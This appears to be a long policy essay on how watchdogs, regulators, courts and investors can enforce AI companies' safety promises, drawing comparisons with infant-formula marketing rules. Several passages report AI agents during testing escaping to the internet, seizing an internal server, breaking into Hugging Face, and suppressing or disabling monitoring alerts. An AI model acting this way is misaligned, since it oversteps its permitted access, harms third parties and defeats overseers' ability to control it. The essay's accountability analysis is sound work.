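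Governments have begun to use their own powers over AI companies. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI around the start of October in an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. Since August the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers and run its own evaluations. It is looking into the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, though Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing.

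The FTC can compel documents and testimony from executives. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the agency also plans to ask METR for information. That could help investigators see more of what METR saw at OpenAI, including material left out of the published report. But METR wrote that it had tried not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate, and a company may well be less willing to open its records to an evaluator if the FTC can ask for them next.

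## What happens when companies can rewrite their own promises?

Even an evaluator who can read all of a company's records needs a promise to compare them with, and an AI company can change its promises. Changing its safety framework usually requires only the approval of its own leadership, whereas a formula manufacturer that wants a provision dropped from the Code has to persuade governments, which wrote it.

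IBFAN's 2017 report drew on three years of evidence, during which the rules changed once, to cover toddler milks. A watchdog checking Anthropic against its own policy over the three years to December 2026 would have had to work with nine versions. Five of them took effect between February and July 2026, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

Companies sometimes change a rule just after breaking it. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) said on its page of policy updates that it had finished a round of safety tests three days after a three-month deadline. The same update extended the deadline to six months. Anthropic reported the lapse itself, and it argued, reasonably, that the shorter interval led to rushed tests. But if the next round had taken five months, a watchdog would have had no breach to report.

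In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote so that its next security standard no longer required it to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It put safeguards under that standard into effect the same month. An outsider can't easily tell whether the company was correcting a badly drafted rule or lowering a standard it would otherwise have missed.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first of these safety frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic said the policy implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. It lists Anthropic's recommendations for what the whole industry should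 do to keep catastrophic risks low, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, compared the old and new policies for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. These are the main changes:

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic will not train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards keep risks "below acceptable levels" | Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors have strong safeguards and it does not |
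| Stopping government-backed hackers from stealing model weights | Anthropic commits to this for more advanced models | Anthropic recommends it for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Once a model can replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic will make a written case that it has dealt with the risks | The threshold is a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one, and the written case is a recommendation for the industry |
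| Reporting on risk | A system card for each major model | Also a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers some unreleased models |

A footnote in the old pledge allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could relax them if its competitors were careless. Now it starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if its competitors are careful or far behind. Its existing safeguards stay in place.

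The new conditions are much harder for a watchdog to check. Suppose Anthropic releases a highly capable model with weak safeguards. To prove a breach, the watchdog would have to show that Anthropic had clear evidence of a large lead, or strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model had contained the risk. Both depend on facts about unreleased models at several companies. Even Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions apply.

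The timing of the change to the research threshold also made it hard to challenge a decision made under the old one. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher, though it found this "increasingly difficult" to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced that threshold with a higher one. Anthropic had been working on a new policy for some time, so it probably wasn't reacting to one model. It also published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. Still, a watchdog that disagreed with the decision had only 14 days to argue its case while the old threshold was in force.

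### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI had already added an exception to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The announcement is the most useful condition for a watchdog because outsiders can see whether OpenAI made one.

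Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, provided for pausing development or deployment, or taking other precautions, if a model approached a danger threshold before the safeguards were ready. In the February 2025 version, the company presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that whether it adopted them itself might depend on what other developers did.

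At the end of 2025, Meta still pledged in its framework that "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers counted Meta among the four companies that had weakened or dropped such pledges. They called the changes "moving the goalposts", Axios reported.

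### The companies' reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to the public depends on what all AI developers do collectively. If one developer pauses to build safeguards while the others continue, it says, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", Gallagher reports. The chief executive of Google DeepMind has also suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

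A formula company could similarly argue that if it alone stops giving free samples to maternity wards, its competitors will win those mothers as customers. The Code applies the same rule to every company, so none can complain that it is the only one bound, although the temptation to cheat remains.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, gave a second reason. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post giving only his own views, he explains that the old policy seemed to require protection against government-backed hackers once models reached the next danger threshold. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach it within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without halting development, potentially for years, or slowing it almost as much.

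Anyone at Anthropic who concluded that a model had crossed the line would therefore have done the company great commercial damage. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked the relevant capabilities. He does not think the pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but he did not want its staff to keep working under it.

This is a serious problem for watchdogs because they rely heavily on what companies report about their own models. A strict promise can make those reports less trustworthy if an honest test result would halt the company's business. But that could equally be a reason to let someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed the limit set by the promise.

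Karnofsky also doubts that a pause by one company would alarm governments into acting. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer argue convincingly that its models posed little risk of helping people make weapons. Nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks that if Anthropic had stopped work on that basis, people would mostly have accused it of raising a false alarm.

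He may be underestimating the effect of a written threshold. He did not believe that any frontier AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Six months later, OpenAI paused some work on Astra after the model reached the Critical threshold in OpenAI's framework. It is unclear how much OpenAI slowed down, but the threshold seems to have had some effect.

Anthropic has also paused releases without having promised to. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a halt to development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wants to slow it down. A pause that was never promised may do as much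 good as a promised one while it lasts, but Anthropic can end it at any time, and watchdogs could not then accuse it of breaking a promise.

Some people who had trusted the old pledge felt misled. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees telling him the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression it had bound itself. Williams and Freund also disliked the revision at first, but came to think an honest statement of what Anthropic would do was better than a pledge it probably wouldn't keep. They argued that if the problem really is collective, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

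### A separate document for California

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law, rather than using its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the policy, with tiers of risk that carry no binding safeguards. Only the framework's vague promises had legal force. The pledge to pause, which Anthropic dropped two months later, was in the more detailed but voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy.

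Anthropic says it wants to keep the Responsible Scaling Policy focused on the gravest dangers. It also uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, while SB 53 defines the term by the number of casualties and the cost of damage. These are fair reasons to have two documents, but they don't explain why the legal one should be weaker. Legal caution could explain that, since a company that puts an ambitious target in the legal document risks a fine for missing it.

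OpenAI also has a separate document for SB 53, the one at issue in the dispute over missing risk tiers. The law doesn't stop either company from weakening its document, but a developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so watchdogs will at least find out.

### Does monitoring discourage firm promises?

Suppose company A promises ten safety measures and carries out eight, while company B promises two and carries out both. A watchdog that reports only broken promises would list two for A and none for B, although A carried out four times as many measures. A third company might reasonably decide to promise as little as B.

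There is some evidence that this happens. Karnofsky wrote that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" policy at the start if he had expected people to treat later revisions as dishonourable. He had an interest in saying this because he was defending an unpopular revision, but it's a plausible account of how people draft these documents. Similarly, xAI published an exact limit on how often its models could lie, and critics caught it exceeding that limit within weeks, which they could not have done to DeepSeek because it has no framework.

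But there seems to be no study of whether accusations make companies' promises vaguer, and Karnofsky complained mainly that Anthropic's decisions were distorted by what it would lose by pausing.

He also credits the policy's successes partly to the fear of embarrassment. Anthropic had publicly set a goal of making its models hard to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Reaching it took work from many departments that had other priorities, and he believes the company would not have got as far without something like the policy. Missing a public goal is less embarrassing if nobody checks. Monitoring may therefore discourage companies from making some ambitious promises but also make them keep others.

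One way watchdogs can reduce the damage is to record changes to promises as well as breaches, as the Midas Project does on its dashboard. Anthropic makes this fairly easy. It keeps old versions of its policy online, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a section on what had changed since the previous report. But for version 3.0 of the policy, the biggest revision, Anthropic's updates page offered no marked-up comparison with the previous text, though it provides them for later versions.

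Anthropic also archives the goals on its safety roadmap in their original wording. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around its weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic itself judged that it had met the goal, but readers can at least see that it didn't soften the goal first.

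A watchdog can also grade all companies' promises and actions against the same list. If the list has ten measures, A gets eight points and B gets two, so B no longer benefits from having promised so little. SaferAI already grades the strength of written frameworks in this way. But a company's grade may fall very little when it drops a promise. Anthropic got a C+ on the AI Safety Index both before and after it dropped the pledge to pause, though the index also covers much else.

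The most thorough remedy is a minimum standard that every company has to meet. A company then can't escape criticism by promising less, because the watchdog judges it against that standard rather than its own promise.

### Formula companies' own policies

The formula campaigners needed the Code as a common minimum because the manufacturers' own policies cover much less. Danone restricts its marketing of milks for babies up to six months old worldwide, but extends this to milks for babies up to twelve months only in countries where child death or malnutrition is more common. Nestlé also applies its stricter rules on milks for babies up to twelve months only in those higher-risk countries, and mainly follows national law elsewhere.

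The toddler milk adverts in Hong Kong's metro stations were for Cow & Gate, a Danone brand. They didn't breach Danone's own promises, because Hong Kong is not one of the higher-risk places and Danone's policy doesn't cover toddler milk anywhere. IBFAN could report them because it measured them against the Code.

IBFAN could also ignore companies' revisions to their own policies. When Baby Milk Action accused Nestlé of quietly loosening its policy in 2010, the alleged change didn't affect what counted as a breach of the Code. A company's own policy is still useful to campaigners, because a company that breaks it can't object that it never agreed to the rule.

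### Which text could AI watchdogs use?

The Seoul commitments are the most obvious candidate for a common standard, since no company can amend them alone. A watchdog could fairly ask how Anthropic's Seoul promise to stop at an intolerable risk fits with version 3.0. But Anthropic could answer that the commitments let each company decide how much risk is intolerable, which is their great weakness as a common standard. Nobody is responsible for closing their gaps either, whereas the World Health Assembly has passed resolutions to update the Code for decades.

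The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is stricter than SB 53. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to METR's comparison of frameworks, signatories of the EU code "will" define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, while SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to thresholds, which "may include" several tiers.

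OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the EU code in 2025. xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Each signatory still chooses its own risk tiers. It gives its full framework to the EU's AI Office but has to publish at most a summary, so a watchdog may not be able to tell whether a company has met the standard or later weakened its framework.

The White House accord of September 2026 is less useful for this purpose. It specifies who should check a company's controls but sets no level of danger at which the company must stop. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

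Gallagher would prefer a system like the one for company accounts in the United States, where an expert non-profit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. Companies can't choose easier rules after a bad year. Gallagher also reports the writer Dean Ball's objection that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. An expert board could revise its rules faster than a legislature, but it would need people who understand frontier models, and many of them work for AI companies.

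The companies are also trying to shape the common rules. Amodei's November essay proposed a law with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. A draft bill from Anthropic had leaked a month earlier. Safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic agreed to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). A law that applied to every developer would address Anthropic's argument about competitors, but a company that drafts the law is still helping to write its own rules. The formula makers' association opposed the Code in 1981, but governments adopted it anyway.

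Until governments agree on something similar for AI, a watchdog could measure every developer, including those that never signed the EU code, against the code's safety chapter. IBFAN does the same with formula companies that never accepted the Code. But the watchdog would have to choose the danger tiers itself, and companies could reasonably object that no government had approved them.

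## What makes a published breach costly for an AI company?

Even a standard that no company could rewrite would need consequences for breaches. As with the formula billboard, a breach is profitable when it earns more than the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. An AI company that releases a model early can gain far more than the billboard's $50,000.

### What a $1 million fine can deter

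SB 53 (California Legislature, *Cal. Business and Professions Code*, 2026) allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, when a large developer fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. The law counts a developer as large from about $500 million in annual revenue. A company at that threshold takes in $1 million about every seventeen and a half hours.

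Suppose that skipping a safeguard lets a company release a model one week early, and that the model adds 10% to its revenue that week:

| Annual revenue | Time to earn $1 million | Extra revenue from the early week | Chance of the maximum fine needed to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 17.5 hours | $0.96 million | 96% |
| $5 billion | 1 hour 45 minutes | $9.6 million | Even certainty is not enough |
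| $50 billion | 10.5 minutes | $96 million | Even certainty is not enough |

The 10% is an assumption, and these sums leave out the cost of running the model and the later revenue from customers who sign up that week and stay for years. Still, a $1 million fine could outweigh the gain only if the gain were tiny by a large company's standards.

OpenAI's experience suggests that a company can gain by skipping a safeguard. Besides the delays it complained about in August, OpenAI said its new protections took "substantial engineering work" and "meaningful compute", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia would dispute that safeguards involve such a trade-off. "There's no conflict between innovation, technology and safety," he said after the White House meeting in September, as Duball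 reported.

OpenAI would owe at most $3 million if a court treated each of the three releases in the Midas Project's September complaint as a separate violation. Fortune (2026) similarly put the possible cost of the group's February accusation at "millions of dollars in fines".

The law's low maximum penalty of $1 million makes more sense for a missing document than for a dangerous release. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature wrote that it intended "to create more transparency" and that safety would also depend on developers "taking due care". Ziosi likewise describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. But $1 million is nearly as weak a punishment for an AI company that ignores a danger threshold as Thailand's $3,000 fine is for a multinational that advertises formula.

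### Who can enforce the state laws?

Only California's attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties. A watchdog can send the attorney general a complaint, but it can't sue a developer under the law itself, whereas India's four named organisations can take a formula company to court.

Employees have a little more power. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, whistleblowers can sue an employer that violates the law's protections and recover their legal costs. But Regulatory Oversight (2025), a legal news site, notes that a court can award only injunctions and lawyers' fees. An engineer fired for reporting a breach might get the job back but could not recover lost pay under this law.

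The California attorney general's office has announced no SB 53 penalty in response to the Midas Project's complaints. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the office says only that it is monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law more broadly.

Two more states will soon have laws similar to California's. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it also covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and it gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's attorney general enforces the law.

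Illinois's SB 315 may do more to increase the chance that someone discovers a breach. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. An auditor could find that a manager had let staff use a model before its safeguards were ready, which outsiders could not learn from system cards.

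More states also mean more officials who might act. If three attorneys general each had a 25% chance of pursuing a breach and decided independently, there would be a 58% chance (1 − 0.75³) that at least one would pursue it. But they would look at the same evidence and might all reach the same conclusion, so the true figure would be lower. The fines would still be small for a company with billions in revenue.

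A court could also weaken all three laws. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, is considering whether a state can make AI companies disclose information about their training data. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit that filed a brief in the case, expects the ruling to have "direct consequences" for SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. The group supports such laws and so has a reason to stress the danger, but all three laws depend on the state's power to compel disclosure.

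In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to improve security throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that can't afford to comply, but he accepted that the rules might be necessary. Such rules would also help a company that wants to keep its promises, because monitoring is less of a competitive disadvantage when the law makes every competitor pay for it too.

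### The European Commission's larger fines

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had this power, along with the power to restrict a model's access to the European market, since 2 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

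For the company with $50 billion in revenue, a fine of 3% is $1.5 billion. A 6.4% chance of paying it would cancel the $96 million the company gained from the early release. The chance is the same for the company with $5 billion, because the fine grows with revenue. Losing access to the European market could cost either company much more.

Only the Commission can impose these penalties on the developer of a general-purpose model. The AI Act gives businesses that build products on such a model a formal right to complain, and it lets a panel of independent scientists send the Commission alerts. A watchdog could take its evidence to either group, but the scientists are probably the better choice, because a start-up whose product runs on OpenAI's models may not want to report its supplier.

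According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month.

However, the law may not cover the break-ins by their agents. The Next Web reported that some lawyers think a research exemption applies to the tests in which the break-ins happened. If the lawyers are right, the largest fines available for AI companies would not apply to the most serious incidents so far. A case over a released model, such as one about a missing risk assessment, would avoid that problem.

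### When a safety promise counts as deception

American consumer protection law bans deceptive business practices, whether or not any AI law applies. The FTC treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is important enough to affect what they do. The company need not have intended to mislead anyone.

Suppose an AI company tells banks that it monitors all of its agents during testing, and a bank buys the product partly for that reason. If the company did not monitor some of the tests, the FTC could call the claim deceptive. The case would be harder to make if the claim appeared only on page 30 of a safety framework that no customer had read. It would be harder still with wording like xAI's, which says only that the company "may utilize" a safeguard.

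The FTC opened an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The day before, Trump had said that the government would "nab" misuse of frontier models, and he listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

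On 14 October, the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that it asked about security incidents and safeguards, and requested marketing materials and documents on privacy policies. Investigators can compare what a company told its customers with what it was doing at the time. A watchdog can help by keeping dated copies of every public promise, including those the company has since rewritten.

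The history of Facebook's privacy promises is the best guide to how this could end:

1. In December 2009 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American watchdog group, and several allies complained to the FTC that Facebook had broken its promises about users' privacy.
2. In 2011 Facebook settled with the FTC and accepted an order not to mislead users about privacy. It paid no fine.
3. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion because, the FTC said, it had violated that order.

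The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception under its general powers, so it needed the order to attach a large penalty to Facebook's voluntary promise. The whole process took almost ten years. The fine was about 9% of Facebook's revenue for the previous year, three times the maximum share allowed under the AI Act. Even so, Facebook's shares rose on the day the fine was reported, presumably because investors had feared something worse.

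State attorneys general have moved faster than the FTC. Several sued OpenAI on the same day the FTC sent its demands, accusing the company of misleading users, including children, about the safety of ChatGPT. Florida had sued in June, and its attorney general wants the court to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Personal liability is harder for a chief executive to dismiss as a business expense than a penalty the company pays.

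California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, 118 days after the company admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up the profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The legal grounds are public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Neither article mentions a claim under SB 53.

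Bonta may have chosen the older laws partly because they let him seek larger penalties. The Unfair Competition Law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but courts can count a great many violations when a company misleads the public. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations. A similar count in a case about a widely used chatbot would lead to a penalty far above SB 53's $1 million.

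OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic's report of break-ins by its own models supports his point. But the deception claim depends on whether what OpenAI told the public was true, not on whether other labs have the same problem.

Some of Bonta's evidence came from OpenAI itself, which is more awkward for watchdogs. According to Boone, Bonta cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. Barmann adds that the complaint lists more than 80 occasions when OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing. If prosecutors mostly punish companies for what they disclose, other companies will disclose less. Judges and officials could reduce that risk by treating concealment more harshly than promptly reported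 incidents.

California also has influence over OpenAI that it lacks over the company's competitors, because a non-profit foundation controls OpenAI and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, oversees charitable assets. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, Bonta negotiated a promise that "safety will be prioritized", according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The promise is vaguer than almost anything in OpenAI's safety framework, but it is riskier to ignore than a promise on a website because OpenAI made it to an official who can sue.

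### Can a non-profit sue?

LASST sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in on 29 September, without waiting for the attorney general. It filed the case in a San Francisco court with the law firm Gerstein Harrow. LASST sued on its own behalf, although Duball calls the case a class action. It wants an injunction rather than damages. The injunction would forbid OpenAI from knowingly breaking into other people's computers, directly or through its agents, and OpenAI would be in contempt of court if it did so again.

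Anyone who sues in an American court normally has to show that the defendant harmed them. This requirement, called standing, is the main obstacle for a watchdog. In 2025 an AI safety advocate named Hunt asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company added safety measures. He claimed that AI was harming the state's economy, culture and safety. Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) reports that the judge found Hunt lacked standing but let him rewrite four of his five claims and try again.

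LASST claims a more specific injury. Its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the break-in, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The California Supreme Court accepted a similar injury as grounds to sue in 2023, when a doctors' association sued the insurer Aetna. If LASST succeeds, other watchdogs could use staff timesheets to establish their right to sue in California, provided that the work was not preparation for a lawsuit.

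OpenAI can't defend itself by arguing that the agents acted alone, because a California law in force since January 2026 bars developers and users of AI from using the defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST still has to prove that OpenAI knew about the access. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports LASST's claim that employees or officers allowed it "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

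The complaint's best evidence on this point may be the timeline. Agents had reached the internet by 26 May and taken control of an internal software server by 26 June. OpenAI shut that server down on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days. But OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the outage didn't understand what the agents had been doing. Internal emails could help settle the matter. Duball reports that the New York Times has seen some in which staff raised security concerns months before the break-in.

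LASST's complaint relies heavily on two reports that OpenAI and METR published on 26 August, 34 days before LASST filed it. An evaluator can supply the facts for a lawsuit without ever accusing a company of anything. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

Hugging Face would have been the obvious plaintiff. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said there were "structural reasons" why it had not sued. He didn't explain them, but a company that hosts AI models has good commercial reasons to stay on friendly terms with a large AI developer. Watchdogs may be useful as plaintiffs because they have no such business to lose.

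LASST could have sued OpenAI for hacking even if OpenAI had never published a safety framework. A lawsuit like this protects the public from a company that promises nothing, but it only works once an agent has done something illegal.

### Customers and employees

A customer who dislikes a chatbot can switch to another in a few minutes, which should make a boycott easier than giving up Nescafé was. The best-known attempt is QuitGPT, which in early 2026 urged people to cancel ChatGPT. Its organisers objected to OpenAI's political connections and later to its agreement with the US Defense Department.

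TechCrunch's *ChatGPT uninstalls surged by 295% after DoD deal* (2026) cites figures from the research firm Sensor Tower showing that nearly four times as many Americans removed the app on 28 February as on the day before. The reaction was real, but a one-day jump doesn't show how many paying customers left for good. It was also a reaction to politics and military use, and a missing risk tier in a system card would be much harder to turn into a popular campaign.

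Business customers may be easier to persuade. A hospital or bank could add a contract clause requiring the developer to follow its own published safety framework, and then cancel or claim compensation if the developer doesn't. A watchdog could draft the clause once and offer it to hundreds of buyers.

Employees have shown that they can force an AI company to change course within days. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Such a threat is powerful because researchers with rare skills are hard to replace.

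But the staff used their power to overrule the board that was supposed to keep the company to its mission. Many of them also owned shares and expected to sell some soon at a high price. Employees who care about safety may press a company to keep its promises, but those who own shares lose money if keeping a promise delays a model. The emails The New York Times saw suggest that warnings from a few people are easy to ignore. Watchdogs would have more influence if they could persuade many staff to demand something specific together, such as the release of a missing report.

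### Shareholders

Anthropic has had public shareholders since 19 November 2026, when its shares began trading. It had sold about $81 billion of them at $83 each, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If a listed company misleads investors, all those who lost money can sue it.

To win such a case, investors generally have to show that the company made a false statement that mattered, that it knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that they lost money when the truth came out. If the false statement was in the documents for the share offering, they don't have to prove intent. Courts tend to dismiss general claims such as "safety is our highest priority" as ordinary boasting. A false statement that the company completed a named test before releasing a model is much riskier.

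A watchdog's report could reveal the truth and cause a company's shares to fall. But the groups that check AI companies mostly work from system cards and other public documents, and courts have sometimes refused to treat such reports as revealing anything new, because investors could have read the same documents. New evidence from a whistleblower or an outside test would be more useful.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots and notes that more autonomous AI could do more harm. Such warnings help a company in court, but they help much less if a danger it describes as possible has already happened and the company kept quiet about it.

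Anthropic was set up as a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a public purpose. Under Delaware law, shareholders who together own at least 2% of a listed public benefit corporation's shares, or $2 million worth if that is less, can sue to enforce this duty. At the offer price, $2 million is about 24,100 shares, which a few wealthy supporters of a watchdog could buy. They would probably lose the suit, because the law protects directors who make an informed decision without a personal interest in it. A campaigner with far fewer shares could still raise a breach at the annual meeting, as the Nestlé boycotters used to do.

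Most investors want profits and may object more to a delay than to a broken promise. Early evidence from Anthropic is mildly encouraging. The company paused the release of new advanced models on 30 November, and by 4 December its shares stood about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune. Many things affect the price of a newly listed share, so this doesn't show that investors liked the pause, but it evidently didn't drive them away.

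### Is a damaged reputation enough?

One argument is that concern for reputation changes companies' behavior faster than courts can. Google published its late model card within weeks, OpenAI dropped its gagging agreements without a lawsuit, and Karnofsky attributed some of Anthropic's safety work to fear of embarrassment.

Good evidence from another industry shows that bad publicity can cost money. In 1989 the American government first published how much toxic waste individual factories released. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies on the list lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day it came out. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell the most went on to cut their emissions more than their competitors did.

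But a law required those companies to report their emissions, and without it investors would have had no figures to react to.

The chemical industry also tried a voluntary scheme. Its American trade association adopted Responsible Care in the late 1980s, a few years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety, but the association had no explicit penalties for breaking them.

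King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the government's emissions data to compare members of the chemical industry's self-regulation scheme with other chemical companies. Dirtier companies were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. Some companies seem to have joined for the reputation and left the work of cutting pollution to others. Members' pollution may have been harder to cut, which would make the comparison unfair. But Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for such differences and found that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the scheme.

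Frontier AI companies are fewer and much better known than most chemical manufacturers, so they can't hide as easily behind a shared label. But the Seoul commitments have the same weakness as Responsible Care, since Mistral got credit for signing without publishing a framework.

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, disagrees with those who rely on reputation. According to Duball, he told NPR that "the only way" to reduce the harm from AI is strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies. This goes slightly too far, since publicity alone has produced some corrections.

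However, those corrections only required publishing a model card or a whistleblowing policy, which costs a company so little that a few days of bad press can be enough to make it worthwhile. Keeping a promise to pause development could cost billions, and the four companies with the best safety grades all weakened that promise. To enforce promises that expensive, a watchdog needs a penalty that grows with the company, such as the Commission's 3% fine, or one that falls on the company's executives personally.

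OpenAI's partial pause of work on Astra is the main exception, because it was expensive and the company announced it before any court order. But the pause came a month after the break-in at Hugging Face, in the same summer that the FTC opened its investigation. Embarrassment alone may have led OpenAI to pause, or its lawyers may have worried about what a judge would think if it didn't.

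## Who should do the checking, and who should pay for it?

A company facing a $1.5 billion fine has good reason to attack the evidence, and can easily do so by asking who paid for it. Formula companies have dealt with three kinds of checker. Campaign groups refuse the industry's money and can see little more than a shopper can. Organizations that run indexes use foundation money to score companies, and talk to the companies during the assessment. Audit firms can interview staff and read company records, but the company is often their client.

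### Campaigners who refuse industry money

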